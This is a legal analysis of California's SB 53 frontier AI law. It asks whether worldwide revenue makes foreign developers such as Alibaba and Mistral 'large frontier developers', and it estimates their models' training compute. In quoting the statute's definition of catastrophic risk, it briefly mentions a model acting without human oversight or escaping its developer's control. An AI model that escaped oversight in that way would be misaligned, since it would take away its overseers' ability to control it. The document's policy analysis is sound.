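# Whether Global Revenue Makes Foreign AI Developers "Large Frontier Developers" under California's SB 53

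## What SB 53 requires and whom it covers

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California statute on AI models trained with the most computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It is mainly a disclosure law. Developers must publish documents about their models and report serious accidents to the state, and they must not punish employees who raise safety concerns. They need no licence, and the state sets no safety standard that models must meet. New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws with similar elements, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three.

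SB 53 places its heaviest duties on companies that meet two tests, one for computing power and one for revenue. Neither test mentions California. Some foreign companies train very large models and earn most of their revenue outside California. Whether SB 53 imposes any duties on them depends first on how the Legislature worded the two tests.

### The compute test and the revenue test

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as signed by Newsom, first applies a compute test. It defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", which are individual arithmetic steps. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material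 modification by the developer.

A company can meet this test before it has a finished model, because starting a training run is enough if the developer intends to use more than 10^26 operations. The definition does not require that anyone outside the company ever use the model. It also has no time limit, so a company that "has trained" a frontier model continues to meet it indefinitely.

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had "annual gross revenues" of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. Unlike the compute test, the revenue test resets every January. Suppose a frontier developer and its affiliates took in $600 million in 2025 and $450 million in 2026. The developer is a large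 frontier developer throughout 2026 and stops being one on 1 January 2027.

The order matters because revenue alone does not bring a company under the act. It does not cover a bank with $50 billion in revenue that has never begun a training run of this size, or a prosperous AI company whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and a model above the compute threshold is a frontier developer and has the lighter set of duties.

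Once a company crosses the compute threshold, all of its gross revenue appears to count, including revenue unrelated to AI. An online retailer or phone maker that trains one frontier model can therefore qualify as a large frontier developer because of its retail or phone sales. The Legislature could have chosen a narrower measure, such as AI revenue alone. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, has since proposed a transparency scheme that would cover developers with more than $500 million in "annual AI-derived revenue" or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending.

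### Who owes which duty

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the act defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or an act equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

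| Duty | Who owes it | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Being one |
| Review the framework at least once a year; publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days | Large frontier developers | Being one; for publication, making the change |
| Send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Large frontier developers | Being one and having such an assessment |
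| Publish a transparency report with basic facts about the model | All frontier developers | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Add summaries of risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps under the framework | Large frontier developers | The same deployment |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | All frontier developers | Discovering the incident or the danger |
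| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers; large ones also answer for statements about their frameworks | Making the statement |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation, and notify them of their rights | All frontier developers; large ones must also run an anonymous channel | Employing such staff |

The central document is the frontier AI framework, in which the developer describes how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only in-house. The developer chooses these practices itself, but the law requires it to follow the framework it publishes.

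For a foreign company, the right-hand column of the table matters more than the middle one. The transparency report is required only when a company deploys a model, so a company can avoid it by keeping the model to itself. The framework, the annual review and the internal-use summaries depend on what the company is, so a large frontier developer that has released nothing anywhere still owes the framework. The definitions also don't limit deployment to any location. To deploy is to give a third party access to a frontier model "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A release only to customers in Shanghai fits that definition as well as a release in San Francisco.

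The lighter duties require little work. The basic transparency report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer may put all this in the model card or system card, the technical description that many AI companies already publish with a new model.

The redaction rules could be more awkward for a foreign company. A developer may redact passages where federal or state law requires it, or to protect trade secrets, public safety, its own cybersecurity or "the national security of the United States". The list does not include foreign law, so a company whose home government forbade a disclosure would have to justify the redaction on one of the listed grounds. This suggests that the drafters had American companies in mind, but it is weak evidence that they meant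 to exclude foreign ones.

### Why size decides enforcement

The penalty section covers four violations: failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with one's own framework. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General may sue to recover it.

All of this applies only to "a large frontier developer." A smaller frontier developer that releases a model without a transparency report has broken the law, but the act gives the Attorney General no penalty to seek. The act preserves remedies under other laws, so the Attorney General might look for another statute to rely on. Employees have clearer recourse against smaller developers, because the act's whistleblower provisions, in the Labor Code, bind every frontier developer regardless of revenue.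 A court may award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. Once the employee has shown that protected activity contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without that activity.

The revenue test therefore determines much of what a developer must do. A developer above the compute threshold with no affiliates might have $2 billion in revenue, $50 million of it from the United States. If revenue from every country counts, the company must publish a framework and is subject to penalties. If only American or Californian revenue counts, it must produce a short report on each release, and the penalty section does not apply to it.

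The maximum penalty for a single violation is modest, at 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that could have to pay it. Penalties for repeated violations would add up, but the act does not specify whether a missing framework counts as one violation or as a new one each day.

### How the revenue threshold arose

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047 of 2024, had no revenue test. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure SB 53 uses, at a cost of more than $100 million. Governor Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which reported in June 2025. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then rewrote SB 53 around the group's recommendations.

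At that stage, compute was the only test. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release of 9 July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's office promised that the bill would "apply only to a small number of well-resourced companies". The draft also included a legislative finding that the compute threshold alone captured only developers rich enough to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

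A week later, an Assembly committee replaced that assurance with a revenue threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis for a 16 July hearing, lists amendments that struck the finding and added a second condition, annual gross revenues above $100 million. Staff cited the Working Group's conclusion that compute thresholds work best as a first filter that takes little effort and identifies companies that may deserve a closer look, and the committee's wish to keep "undue burdens" off smaller start-ups.

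The committee took its figure from an industry proposal, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, published that same month. The paper had suggested a cutoff on the order of $100 million in revenue or, alternatively, $1 billion a year in research and development or capital spending. The committee adopted only the revenue cutoff. A developer with rich backers and hardly any sales, which plausibly describes a laboratory that gives its models away, therefore falls below the threshold unless its affiliates' revenue puts it over. The July wording did not count affiliates' revenue, only that of "the person" who had trained the model.

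Wiener's amendments of 5 September 2025 gave the bill its present structure. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) for its second hearing, on 11 September, the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, also reported that the bill had grown weaker after technology industry lobbying.

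The September version reaches further than July's in two respects. The July draft had a single category and imposed no duties on developers with less than $100 million in revenue. The September amendments brought those developers back under the bill with the lighter duties. They also added the words about affiliates, so a company can no longer stay under the threshold by placing its model laboratory in a subsidiary with few sales. In a coalition letter reprinted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the bill's sponsors still promised "no burden on smaller companies", but they were describing an earlier draft.

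In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected to any test of developer size, arguing that the law should follow the risk of the model. The Working Group's report had also called generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" because they may miss small companies with powerful models (its example was the Chinese developer DeepSeek) and may cover giant companies from other industries that are merely trying out AI. The lighter duties partly address the first problem, and the compute test largely addresses the second, since experimenting with AI does not take 10^26 operations.

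The committee's explanations of the revenue threshold address a company's size but not where its revenue comes from. DeepSeek likewise came up in the debate as a company too small to meet the threshold. The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to the amendments 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

The enacted findings keep the original aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". That aim gives some support to counting worldwide revenue, because a company with $10 billion in foreign sales is not small. But it does not settle the matter, since legislators who were thinking about start-ups may not have considered foreign conglomerates.

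No state agency can settle the question by regulation either. The July draft would have let the Attorney General redefine which developers are covered. Under the enacted version, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature each year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. Among other things, the department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a company meets the definitions, which is hard if the company is privately held and publishes no accounts.

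### What the definitions leave out

The act does not define "gross revenues" or specify an accounting standard, a rule for converting currencies, or where the revenue must arise. Its definition of a frontier developer does not limit where the developer trains or deploys the model, and does not require the person to be "doing business in California", a condition that appears in other California statutes.

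The Legislature could have used narrower wording. The bill's own digest describes an existing law on training data that applies to AI systems "made publicly available to Californians for use". SB 53 contains no comparable limit. The closest provision is a venue rule for whistleblowers, which lets an employee seek an injunction in any county where the violation occurred or where the person "resides or transacts business". That rule governs only where the employee can file and does not narrow the class of frontier developers.

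SB 53's definitions do not require a developer to do business in California, though some lawyers write as if they did. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) addresses its advice to any company that "does business in California and develops foundation models", which is a sensible description of the clients most likely to need it. A court might still adopt a similar limit, because courts presume that a state legislature does not mean to govern conduct outside the state. New York's legislature wrote a territorial limit into its own version of the law. California's instead told courts to construe SB 53 liberally to carry out its purposes, which, if anything, favours a broad reading.

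Read literally, the definitions cover a company in Paris or Hangzhou that has begun a training run of more than 10^26 operations and whose corporate group took in $501 million last year. They apply even if none of that money came from California and no one in the state has used the model.

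## Does "annual gross revenues" mean worldwide revenue? Four other California statutes compared

Read literally, SB 53 counts revenue from every country and requires no connection to California. A court could accept the first point without the second, counting a company's worldwide revenue but holding that the act applies only to companies that do some business in the state. Several earlier California laws work that way.

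This section compares SB 53 with four other California laws. The Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010 makes large retailers and manufacturers disclose what they do to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their supply chains. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018 gives residents rights over the personal information that businesses collect about them. SB 253 of 2023 makes large companies report their greenhouse gas emissions. AB 2013 of 2024 makes developers of generative AI publish documentation about their training data.

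### How the Legislature worded them

The Supply Chains Act is the most explicit about worldwide revenue. It covers retail sellers and manufacturers "doing business in this state" whose "annual worldwide gross receipts" exceed $100 million, according to the text FindLaw publishes as current to 1 January 2026. The act uses the state tax code's definitions of "doing business" and "gross receipts."

The CCPA comes closest to SB 53. It covers a for-profit entity that collects consumers' personal information, "does business in the State of California" and meets at least one of several thresholds. An entity meets the revenue threshold if it "had annual gross revenues in excess of" $25 million "in the preceding calendar year", according to the text of a 2023 bill reproduced by the legislative database LegiPlex. SB 53 uses the same wording with a figure of $500 million. The CCPA's figure is adjusted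 periodically and has been $26.625 million since 1 January 2025, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis.

SB 253 covers companies that have "total annual revenues" above $1 billion, do business in California, and were formed under the law of a US state, the District of Columbia or the federal government, according to the California Air Resources Board staff's *Public Hearing to Consider the Proposed California Corporate Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2025). SB 261, a companion law on climate-related financial risk, has the same conditions except that its revenue threshold is $500 million, the figure in SB 53.

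AB 2013 has no revenue test. Its duty depends on whether Californians can use the system, according to the California Legislature's digest to SB 53.

### Which revenue counts

In ordinary usage, a company's annual gross revenues are everything it takes in over a year before subtracting costs, wherever its customers live. A court that wanted to count only revenue from California would have to add words to SB 53. The Legislature includes such words when it wants to limit a measure to California. For example, one part of the tax code's definition of doing business measures property "of the taxpayer in this state".

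California's Attorney General has answered this question for the CCPA. When the office was writing regulations under that law, ten commenters asked whether the $25 million threshold meant revenue from Californians or revenue worldwide. The office replied in *FSOR Appendix A*, a table of responses to public comments, that the statute "does not limit the revenue threshold to revenue generated in California" or from its residents. It added that a regulation imposing such a limit would be inconsistent with the CCPA.

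The reply has limited authority. Stradling's *PrivacyMinded CCPA Insight*, a law firm note, dates it to 1 June 2020, counts it as one of 1,411 such replies, and points out that the document containing them lacks the force of law. The reply also concerns a different statute. But only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the Legislature chose the CCPA's phrase five years after the office published its reading. Courts sometimes infer that a legislature reusing a phrase accepts its settled meaning. That inference is weaker when the meaning comes from an agency's correspondence rather than a court judgment.

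SB 253 defines neither "revenue" nor "doing business", so the California Air Resources Board borrowed from the tax code. The July 2026 version of its rule, *Article 6* (2026), defines revenue as "gross receipts" as the tax code defines them. These are the full amount a business receives from selling property, performing services, or letting others use its property or capital, without subtracting the cost of goods sold. They include transactions whose income "would be recognized if the transaction were in the United States", so a French company's sale to a German customer counts even if American tax law recognises no income from it.

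The Board therefore adopted a worldwide revenue test under a statute that does not contain the word "worldwide". Greenberg Traurig's *CARB Adopts Initial Climate Disclosure Reporting Regulations to Implement SB 253* also describes the threshold as $1 billion in "total global annual revenue". The rule took effect on 12 October 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026). The rule does not govern SB 53, but it is a recent example of a California agency interpreting an undefined revenue test.

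The main argument against counting worldwide revenue comes from the Supply Chains Act. The Legislature wrote "worldwide gross receipts" in that 2010 act, so it knew how to specify worldwide revenue, but it did not do so in SB 53. Courts also prefer readings that give every word effect, and "worldwide" would have been unnecessary in the 2010 act if "gross receipts" already included foreign receipts.

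This argument is reasonable but not strong. Legislatures often add a word to remove a doubt, and doubt was natural in a law that borrows its definitions from a state tax code, where it often matters how much of a company's income belongs to California. If leaving out "worldwide" limited a threshold to Californian revenue, the CCPA's threshold would be limited too, but the Attorney General has called that limit inconsistent with the CCPA. The same reasoning supports the opposite reading, since the Legislature also knew how to write "in this state" and left that out of SB 53.

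SB 53's structure favours the worldwide reading. The act adds a developer's revenue to that of its affiliates, and it does not limit affiliates to companies in California or the United States. This makes most sense as a way to measure the whole group's resources. The affiliate rule does not settle the point, because one could still count only the group's Californian sales, but those sales would be an odd test of whether a developer can afford the heavier duties.

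The Legislature wanted the "large frontier developer" category to depend on a developer's resources. It directed the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition "so that it applies to well-resourced frontier developers". Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection likewise said that the two tiers put the stricter duties on "better-resourced" companies. Revenue earned abroad is part of a developer's resources because it can pay for a safety team just as California revenue can.

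A California-only test would also exclude companies that the Legislature plainly had in mind. A developer that earns a tenth of its revenue in California would need more than $5 billion worldwide to cross the threshold. An American company with a frontier model and $3 billion in revenue, with the same share of it from California, would have only the lighter duties. That would be a strange result, because the Legislature meant to spare small companies.

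Outsiders could also rarely check a California-only threshold, because listed companies publish their total revenue but seldom their revenue for a single American state. Such a threshold would fit poorly with the department's instruction to favour definitions that outsiders can verify, although that instruction applies to future recommendations and does not govern how a court reads the present text.

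The evidence makes worldwide revenue much the better reading of "annual gross revenues", but how to calculate that revenue remains uncertain. The SB 253 rule excludes transactions between companies in the same tax reporting group, while SB 53 does not specify whether a sale from a parent to its subsidiary counts. The SB 253 rule also uses the lower of a company's last two fiscal years, so that one unusual sale does not bring a company under the law, while SB 53 uses only the preceding calendar year. Under SB 53, a developer whose revenue jumped from $300 million to $900 million would become a large frontier developer the following January, a year earlier than under the SB 253 method.

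Revenue is also harder to prove for a foreign developer that files no California tax return. The law firm Proskauer reported that the Air Resources Board had pointed companies to particular lines on their state tax returns to check their revenue, and this developer would have no return to check.

### Whether a developer needs a link to California

All four comparison laws require a link to the state. In the Supply Chains Act, the CCPA and SB 253, that link is a separate condition alongside the revenue test. Revenue measures a company's size, while doing business in California gives the state a reason to regulate it. Staff of the California Air Resources Board made this distinction explicit when they explained that their definitions would confine the SB 253 rule to companies with "a meaningful presence or operation in the state".

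The California Office of the Attorney General also treated revenue and doing business in California as separate conditions. When a commenter complained about the treatment of out-of-state businesses, the office answered that the CCPA does not distinguish between businesses by location and that the test is whether they do business in California. This requirement limits the effect of the office's broad reading of revenue. A furniture maker in Milan with €100 million in sales and no Californian customers would pass the revenue threshold but still have no obligations under the CCPA.

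SB 53 lacks that safeguard, and the omission is hard to attribute to ignorance of the usual wording, because Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 253 and SB 53. His 2023 climate bill, SB 253, required a company to be American and to do business in California, but his AI bill two years later included neither requirement. If "worldwide" in a 2010 law is evidence of what the Legislature could have written, then "does business in California" in a 2023 law by the same author is much stronger evidence.

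SB 53 may omit a doing-business condition because it would exclude developers whose models could cause harm in California even though they do no business there. The act's definition of catastrophic risk covers harm from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, and the 50 victims need not be Californians. For example, someone could steal a model from a data centre in Asia and use it to attack a Californian hospital, even if the developer had never sold anything in the state.

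But the drafters may have left out a territorial condition because they didn't need one for the companies they had in mind. A $25 million revenue threshold with no other limit would cover ordinary businesses across the world, so the CCPA almost had to include a territorial condition. SB 53's compute test already limited the law to a handful of developers, most of them well known in Sacramento, and the drafters could easily have assumed that these companies did business in California. If so, the omission is little evidence of whether SB 53 covers a developer with no business in the state.

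There is also some precedent for reading an unwritten California link into a statutory threshold. In 2020 the CCPA still had a threshold based on the personal information of 50,000 consumers, households or devices. The definitions of "household" and "device" did not mention California, but the Attorney General's office concluded that it "would be unreasonable" to include households and devices with no connection to a California resident. It relied on the neighbouring word "consumer", which the statute defines as a resident of the state. SB 53 has no such definition, so a court would have to find the link elsewhere, most likely in the general presumption that state statutes do not govern conduct abroad.

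Whether or not a court requires a link to California, it would be a mistake to read "gross revenues" as California revenue only. If the concern is that SB 53 reaches companies with no tie to the state, that reading would relieve them of the framework requirement but still leave them owing a transparency report on every release, because the lighter duties have no revenue test. It would also exempt from the framework requirement some large American developers that plainly have ties to the state. Requiring some connection to California would address the concern directly for both tiers and leave the revenue test to measure size.

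The choice of link would then matter a great deal. The state's tax test, for example, is easy to meet. According to the California Franchise Tax Board's *Doing business in California*, a company does business in the state if it engages in any transaction there for financial gain, or is organised or commercially domiciled there. It also qualifies if its Californian sales exceed $757,070 or a quarter of its total sales, whichever is less, or if its Californian property or payroll exceeds $75,707 or a quarter of its total in that category, whichever is less (2025 figures).

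The Air Resources Board's definition of doing business in California, written for SB 253, is narrower. It drops the property and payroll tests and exempts a company whose only business in the state is paying employees. A foreign AI developer with a few researchers in Palo Alto and no Californian customers could meet the tax agency's test through one researcher's salary, but it would not be doing business in California under the Board's rule. The Board also applies its test to each company separately, so a foreign parent that sold only through a local subsidiary might not be covered.

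The CCPA is less helpful here. Commenters told the Attorney General that the undefined phrase "does business in the State of California" left foreign corporations without guidance. The office replied that the phrase should be read according to its plain meaning and other California law.

### One developer under the five laws

Suppose a French company with no affiliates earns $5 billion a year outside the United States and $20 million in California. It has trained a model above the compute threshold, and members of the public in California pay to use its chatbot, which collects their personal information.

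| Law | Revenue test | Link to California | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Met if all revenue counts; not met if only Californian revenue counts | None in the text | Yes; as a large frontier developer if all revenue counts |
| CCPA | Met: $5.02 billion against $26.625 million | Sales to Californians | Yes |
| Supply Chains Act | Met: $5.02 billion against $100 million | Sales in California | Probably not, because it is neither a retailer nor a manufacturer |
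| SB 253 | Met: $5.02 billion against $1 billion | Sales in California | No, because it is a French entity |
| AB 2013 | None | Californians can use the chatbot | Yes |

In the CCPA row, the company's $20 million in California revenue is below the $26.625 million threshold, so it meets the revenue test only because its foreign revenue counts. Without that revenue, it might still qualify as a "business" under another threshold, such as the one for handling many residents' data. Its California sales are about 26 times the tax agency's threshold for doing business in the state.

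Under the Supply Chains Act, a company is a retail seller or manufacturer if its California tax return lists retail trade or manufacturing as its principal business activity. A chatbot company would normally list something else and fall outside the act, but an online retailer or phone maker that also trained frontier models could be covered.

If the same business had incorporated in Delaware, SB 253 would require it to report its emissions, because $5.02 billion far exceeds the threshold and the sales in California satisfy the Board's test. If the French company instead sold in California through a Delaware subsidiary with $20 million in revenue, neither company would have to report, because the parent is foreign and the subsidiary is too small by itself. SB 53 would combine their revenue. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports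 that in November 2026 a federal appeals court declined to block SB 253's duty to report emissions from a company's own sources and from the energy it buys. The duty to report other indirect emissions, planned for 2027, is on hold.

SB 53 omits the words "doing business in California," but the omission makes no difference for this developer, which does business there on any plausible definition. Its status depends on which revenue counts. If all of its revenue counts, it must have a frontier AI framework and is subject to penalties. If only the $20 million counts, it has 4 percent of the revenue it would need to be a large frontier developer.

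If the company closes its accounts in California, blocks users there and still earns $5 billion elsewhere, the CCPA and AB 2013 no longer apply to it. But it remains a large frontier developer under the literal definitions in SB 53, unless a court interprets the statute as requiring a link to California.

A harder case is a developer that earns all its revenue outside California but lets anyone download its open-weight model for free. If a court applied the tax agency's test, the developer could fall outside SB 53, because a free download might not be a transaction for financial gain. The developer would be covered if the court instead followed AB 2013 and asked whether Californians could use the model.

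## Alibaba and Mistral: when revenue is high enough but training compute may not be

Revenue and links to California matter only for a company that meets SB 53's compute test. Few foreign AI developers have the chips to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer and cloud provider that develops the Qwen models, has far more revenue than the act requires, so its status depends on compute. Mistral AI, a Paris developer, almost certainly had too little revenue in 2025 but will probably have enough in 2026. If so, its status from January 2027 will also depend on compute.

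### What the two companies earn

Alibaba had revenue of 271.5 billion yuan in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, 10 percent more than a year earlier. Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* converts this to about $40.5 billion. Alibaba's status during 2026 depends on its 2025 revenue, which was also far above the $500 million threshold. The growth rate implies revenue of about 247 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2025 alone.

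Alibaba would pass a $500 million test even if only AI revenue counted. Rao Fuying (饶富英, 2026) reports in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (Tencent News) that the company's AI laboratory and applications division brought in 4.4 billion yuan in the September 2026 quarter. That is about $660 million at Telecompaper's exchange rate. The division lost 10.5 billion yuan before interest, taxes and some other items, but losses do not reduce gross revenue.

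Mistral is a private company and publishes much less. TIME (2026) put its "annualized revenue" at $400 million in early 2026, which means revenue from a recent period, often one month, projected over a whole year. Mistral was growing quickly, so it must have earned less than $400 million during 2025. Regardless of which models it has trained, it is not a large frontier developer in 2026 unless it has an affiliate with substantial revenue.

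Mistral's position will probably change in January. In May 2026 it said it was aiming for €1 billion in revenue that year, or $1.17 billion at the rate VentureBeat used. SB 53's $500 million threshold is about €427 million at the same rate, so Mistral could earn less than half its target and still exceed the threshold. If its annualized revenue were $400 million on 1 January and rose steadily, it would need to reach only $600 million by 31 December for the year's total to be $500 million.

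Mistral has also raised €3 billion from investors, at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Investment is not revenue, so this money does not count towards the revenue threshold. But it makes a large training run easier to afford, and the company plans to use some of it to add computing capacity for training.

### How to estimate training compute

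Developers seldom publish the number of operations they used to train a model, so outsiders have to estimate it. The main public source is Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute with a database of more than 3,200 AI systems. When Epoch lacks a developer's own figure, it can often work from the size of the model and the amount of training data, using a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

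Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes. As the model reads a token and predicts the next one, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

The word "active" matters because a dense model uses all of its parameters on every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through a few of them. Alibaba's largest models are mixture-of-experts models.

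Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen3-235B, for example, has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active, and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (22 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12), or about 4.8 × 10^24 operations, which is about a twentieth of SB 53's threshold. Epoch AI lists the same figure and grades it "likely".

The training compute of Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship model of September 2025, is harder to estimate. Alibaba Cloud says the model has more than 1 trillion parameters and that the company pretrained it on 36 trillion tokens. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Epoch estimates 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which corresponds to about 70 billion active parameters, but grades this figure "speculative".

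Alibaba's own numbers limit how wrong that estimate could be. If 4 percent of a trillion parameters were active, pretraining would have taken about 0.9 × 10^25 operations. If the share were a little over 9 percent, as in Qwen3-235B, it would have taken 2.0 × 10^25. To reach 10^26 on 36 trillion tokens, the model would need about 463 billion active parameters, nearly half the total, which would be extremely unusual for a mixture-of-experts model. Later training could add to these figures, but it would have to use several times as much compute as pretraining to reach 10^26.

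### How far the 2026 models are from the threshold

Alibaba has released two larger flagships since then. Qwen3.8-Max, released in August 2026, has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active, according to The Decoder. Qwen4-Max, released on 16 November, has the same total but only 71 billion active parameters, according to Stegmüller's *Qwen4-Max*.

The missing number is the amount of training data. Alibaba had not published a technical report when Qwen3.8-Max came out, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods as undisclosed. The table therefore uses an assumed 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, and also shows how many tokens would bring each model to the threshold. It includes Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot that has 104 billion active parameters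 according to its model card, *Kimi K3*.

| Model | Active parameters | Pretraining compute at 36 trillion tokens | Tokens needed to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 | 175 trillion |
| Qwen4-Max | 71 billion | 1.5 × 10^25 | 235 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 2.2 × 10^25 | 160 trillion |

To reach SB 53's compute threshold through pretraining alone, Alibaba would have needed almost five times as much data for Qwen3.8-Max as for Qwen3-Max, and six and a half times as much for Qwen4-Max. Such totals are possible because developers can repeat data or generate more with other models, but they would be a large increase in one year.

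Using total parameters gives a very different answer. If Qwen3.8-Max were a dense model with 2.4 trillion parameters, training it on 36 trillion tokens would take about 5.2 × 10^26 operations, five times the threshold. News reports usually lead with the total parameter count, which can make a model look much closer to SB 53's definition than it is.

The larger uncertainty is how much compute went to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. SB 53 counts this compute too. For each token, generating an attempt takes about 2 operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes about 6 more. If pretraining took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, Qwen3.8-Max would reach the threshold if Alibaba then trained it on about 105 trillion tokens of its own attempts. That would take almost four times as much compute as pretraining.

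Smaller changes in both inputs could have the same result. Reinforcement learning would need 1.4 times as much compute as pretraining with 72 trillion pretraining tokens, or about 0.6 times as much with 108 trillion. Alibaba emphasises reinforcement learning for long tasks that the model carries out alone in its release notes, so its reinforcement learning compute may be substantial. The act also leaves room for dispute over which compute counts. If a court decided that only the learning steps "train" a model, and not the generation of attempts, the reinforcement learning total would fall by about a quarter.

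Alibaba could pay for a training run above the threshold. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at a precision that developers commonly use for training, and might average 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 chips 100 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost around $140 million. Alibaba's capital spending in the September quarter was 50.5 billion yuan, or about $7.5 billion.

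Getting and keeping enough chips is harder. According to Rao, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in November that changes in national policies on computing power might lead the company to lower its long-term capacity targets. Alibaba also needs many of its chips to serve cloud customers and run its own chatbot. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that many Chinese and open-model companies had about a tenth of the compute of their leading competitors.

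Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for frontier models grows about fivefold a year. If Alibaba had kept up that pace from Qwen3-Max's 1.5 × 10^25 in September 2025, it would have reached 10^26 in about 14 months, in November 2026. However, the number of active parameters has barely risen since then, so nearly all the growth would have had to come from more data and more reinforcement learning.

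Alibaba's released models are most likely below the threshold, by a factor of perhaps two to five once reinforcement learning is included. The evidence is too thin to rule out that Qwen3.8-Max or Qwen4-Max crossed it. There is also little evidence about unreleased models or training runs now in progress, either of which could make Alibaba a frontier developer.

There is less evidence about Mistral's training compute. Epoch AI lists the figure for Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, as unknown. A new Mistral model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 167 trillion tokens to cross the threshold on pretraining alone. The €3 billion round would easily cover the $140 million cost of such a run. But Mistral earned less than $400 million in 2025, so it is unlikely to have made one before the round, and its plan to expand computing capacity does not show that it has started one since.

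No Chinese or European developer is above 10^26 in these figures. Epoch's 2025 estimates are 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and between 3.4 and 4.4 × 10^24 for models from three other Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The models Epoch places above the threshold include the American company xAI's Grok 3, at 3.5 × 10^26, and Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American group, and Epoch lists the compute of its recent Gemini models as unknown.

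Commentators on SB 53 mention DeepSeek more than any other foreign developer. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, wrote that the act's threshold would not capture "DeepSeek's latest models". That was correct in October 2025, when they wrote it, because Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.1 took 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4% of the threshold, but it isn't evidence about models DeepSeek has trained since.

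### When a company becomes covered

The revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, but Alibaba's financial year ends in March, so its annual report for fiscal 2026 covers April 2025 to March 2026. Its revenue for calendar 2026 is the sum of the last quarter of fiscal 2026 and the first three quarters of fiscal 2027. This is simple to calculate because Alibaba's quarters match calendar quarters, and the company clearly passes the revenue test anyway.

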